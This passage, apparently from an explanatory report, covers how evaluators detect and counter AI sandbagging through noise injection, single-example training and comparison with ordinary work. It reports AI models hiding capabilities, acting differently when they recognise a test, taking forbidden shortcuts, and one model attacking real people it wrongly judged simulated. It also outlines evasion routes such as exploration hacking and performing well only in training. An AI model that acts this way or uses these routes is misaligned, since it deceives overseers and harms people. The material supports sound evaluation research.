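Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tests where their models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tests where they were performing well. The difference is probably real (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlapped too much to classify a single model. Models that were only instructed to underperform had ratios of about 2. The method therefore seems to detect underperformance much better when it comes from an instruction than when it comes from training.

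Picking the best of many scores can also make a model appear to improve by luck. Suppose an honest model has a true success rate of 50%, and noise has no effect on it. If an evaluator runs ten independent tests of 100 questions each, the best score will average about 58%, or about 1.15 times the true rate. An evaluator should therefore confirm an improvement by repeating the best noise setting on new questions. This takes a lot of computing for long agent tasks, and only someone who has the model's weights can use the method.

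### Recovering ability through training

Training on the test was the most effective method in the auditing game. The auditors trained a model many times on a single example, which paired a question the model struggled with and a correct solution written by a stronger model. One example is too little to teach a broad new skill, so if the model then does much better on the whole test, it probably had most of the ability already.

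Training recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance on the tests where the auditors tried it. It also raised Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 percentage points, but only in an analysis after the game, because the auditors had run out of time to train on tasks that use tools. With its password, Oak improved by only 13 points, so training raised its score by more than it had been hiding.

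Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the example contained a winning sequence of moves. The auditors also kept the training stage with the highest test score, which lets luck raise the result somewhat, as choosing the best noise level does.

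These gains are false alarms only if the evaluator wants to detect sandbagging, because the reason for a low score matters less when the goal is to measure what a model can do. Suppose a model reports a 0.30 chance of success on a class of tasks, succeeds on 30% of them, and then succeeds on 60% after training on one example. Its report understated what it could do with very little help, whether or not it had predicted the improvement. The evaluator can base safeguards on the 60%. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, and treat detection as a separate, harder problem.

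The training has to use examples from the test in question. An example science question raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points, but examples from other tests barely raised Oak's. If a model stops underperforming on mathematics, a developer can't assume it has also stopped on biology.

For open-ended research, there may be no correct solution to train on. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning on the model's own graded attempts. This training can only reinforce successes that the model produces, so a sandbagging model can resist by withholding them, which it can't do when someone else supplies the solution. Researchers call this exploration hacking. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and the developer samples 800, there is a 45% chance that none will succeed. A model could also perform well wherever it suspects that it is in training and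 continue to underperform elsewhere.

Neither of these strategies appeared in the game, whose models had learned to underperform as a fixed response to certain inputs. A model that sandbags because of a goal might be harder to change, but also easier to catch if it has to reason in writing about when and how to fail. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with training may not carry over to such models.

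### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods measure how a model behaves while someone is testing it. If a model can do 62% of its tasks but drops to 30% whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the tests, its measured success rate will be 46%. Adding more tests of the same kind makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 62%.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can tell a test from real use and whether they tend to do so. A model might answer correctly when asked but never raise the question on its own. Summerfield and colleagues add that recognising a test in someone else's transcript doesn't show that a model applies the same judgement to its own situation.

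By late 2026, models were often raising the question of whether they were being evaluated. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

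A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring whether it acts, because they look inside the model for signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an evaluator can't use the 43% figure to work out how to correct a test score.

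In a small experiment, a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, cheated less when told it was being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the model a task that it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author describes the work as very tentative, and it concerns cheating, not hidden ability. But a model that behaves differently when it knows about a test has one of the things it would need to sandbag selectively.

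Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that such people were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that hides its capabilities in tests could similarly underperform on real work because it mistakes the work for a test.

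This weakens the audits described earlier. Random selection protects them only if the checked tasks look like all the others. A platform can ensure this for ordinary work by deciding whether to grade each task only after the agent has finished it, so the agent can't tell while working which tasks will be graded. A test set used only for audits lacks this protection, even if its answers stay secret.

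Ordinary work can also expose a model that performs well for users but deliberately does worse for evaluators. If a model succeeds on 62% of its paid programming tasks but only 30% of similar tasks in a danger assessment, the gap needs an explanation. The bound used for exaggerated reports implies that about 60 graded tests are enough to tell the two rates apart, if the platform already has a precise estimate of the first. The two sets of tasks have to be equally hard, because a difference in difficulty could also produce the gap.

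For the most dangerous abilities, there may be no ordinary work to compare with test results. A question about making a biological weapon looks like a test wherever it appears, and an evaluator can't wait for a model to show the skill in real use. The evaluator has to decide how much to trust a low score. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a 20% chance that it would hide the ability if it had it. Suppose also that the tests always reveal an ability that a model doesn't hide. A low score reduces the chance that the model has the ability to 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17%, and more tests of the same kind can't reduce it further. If training on one example exposed nine out of ten models that were hiding the ability, a score that stayed low after training would reduce the chance to about 2%. Nobody has measured how often such training exposes models that sandbag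 because of their own goals.
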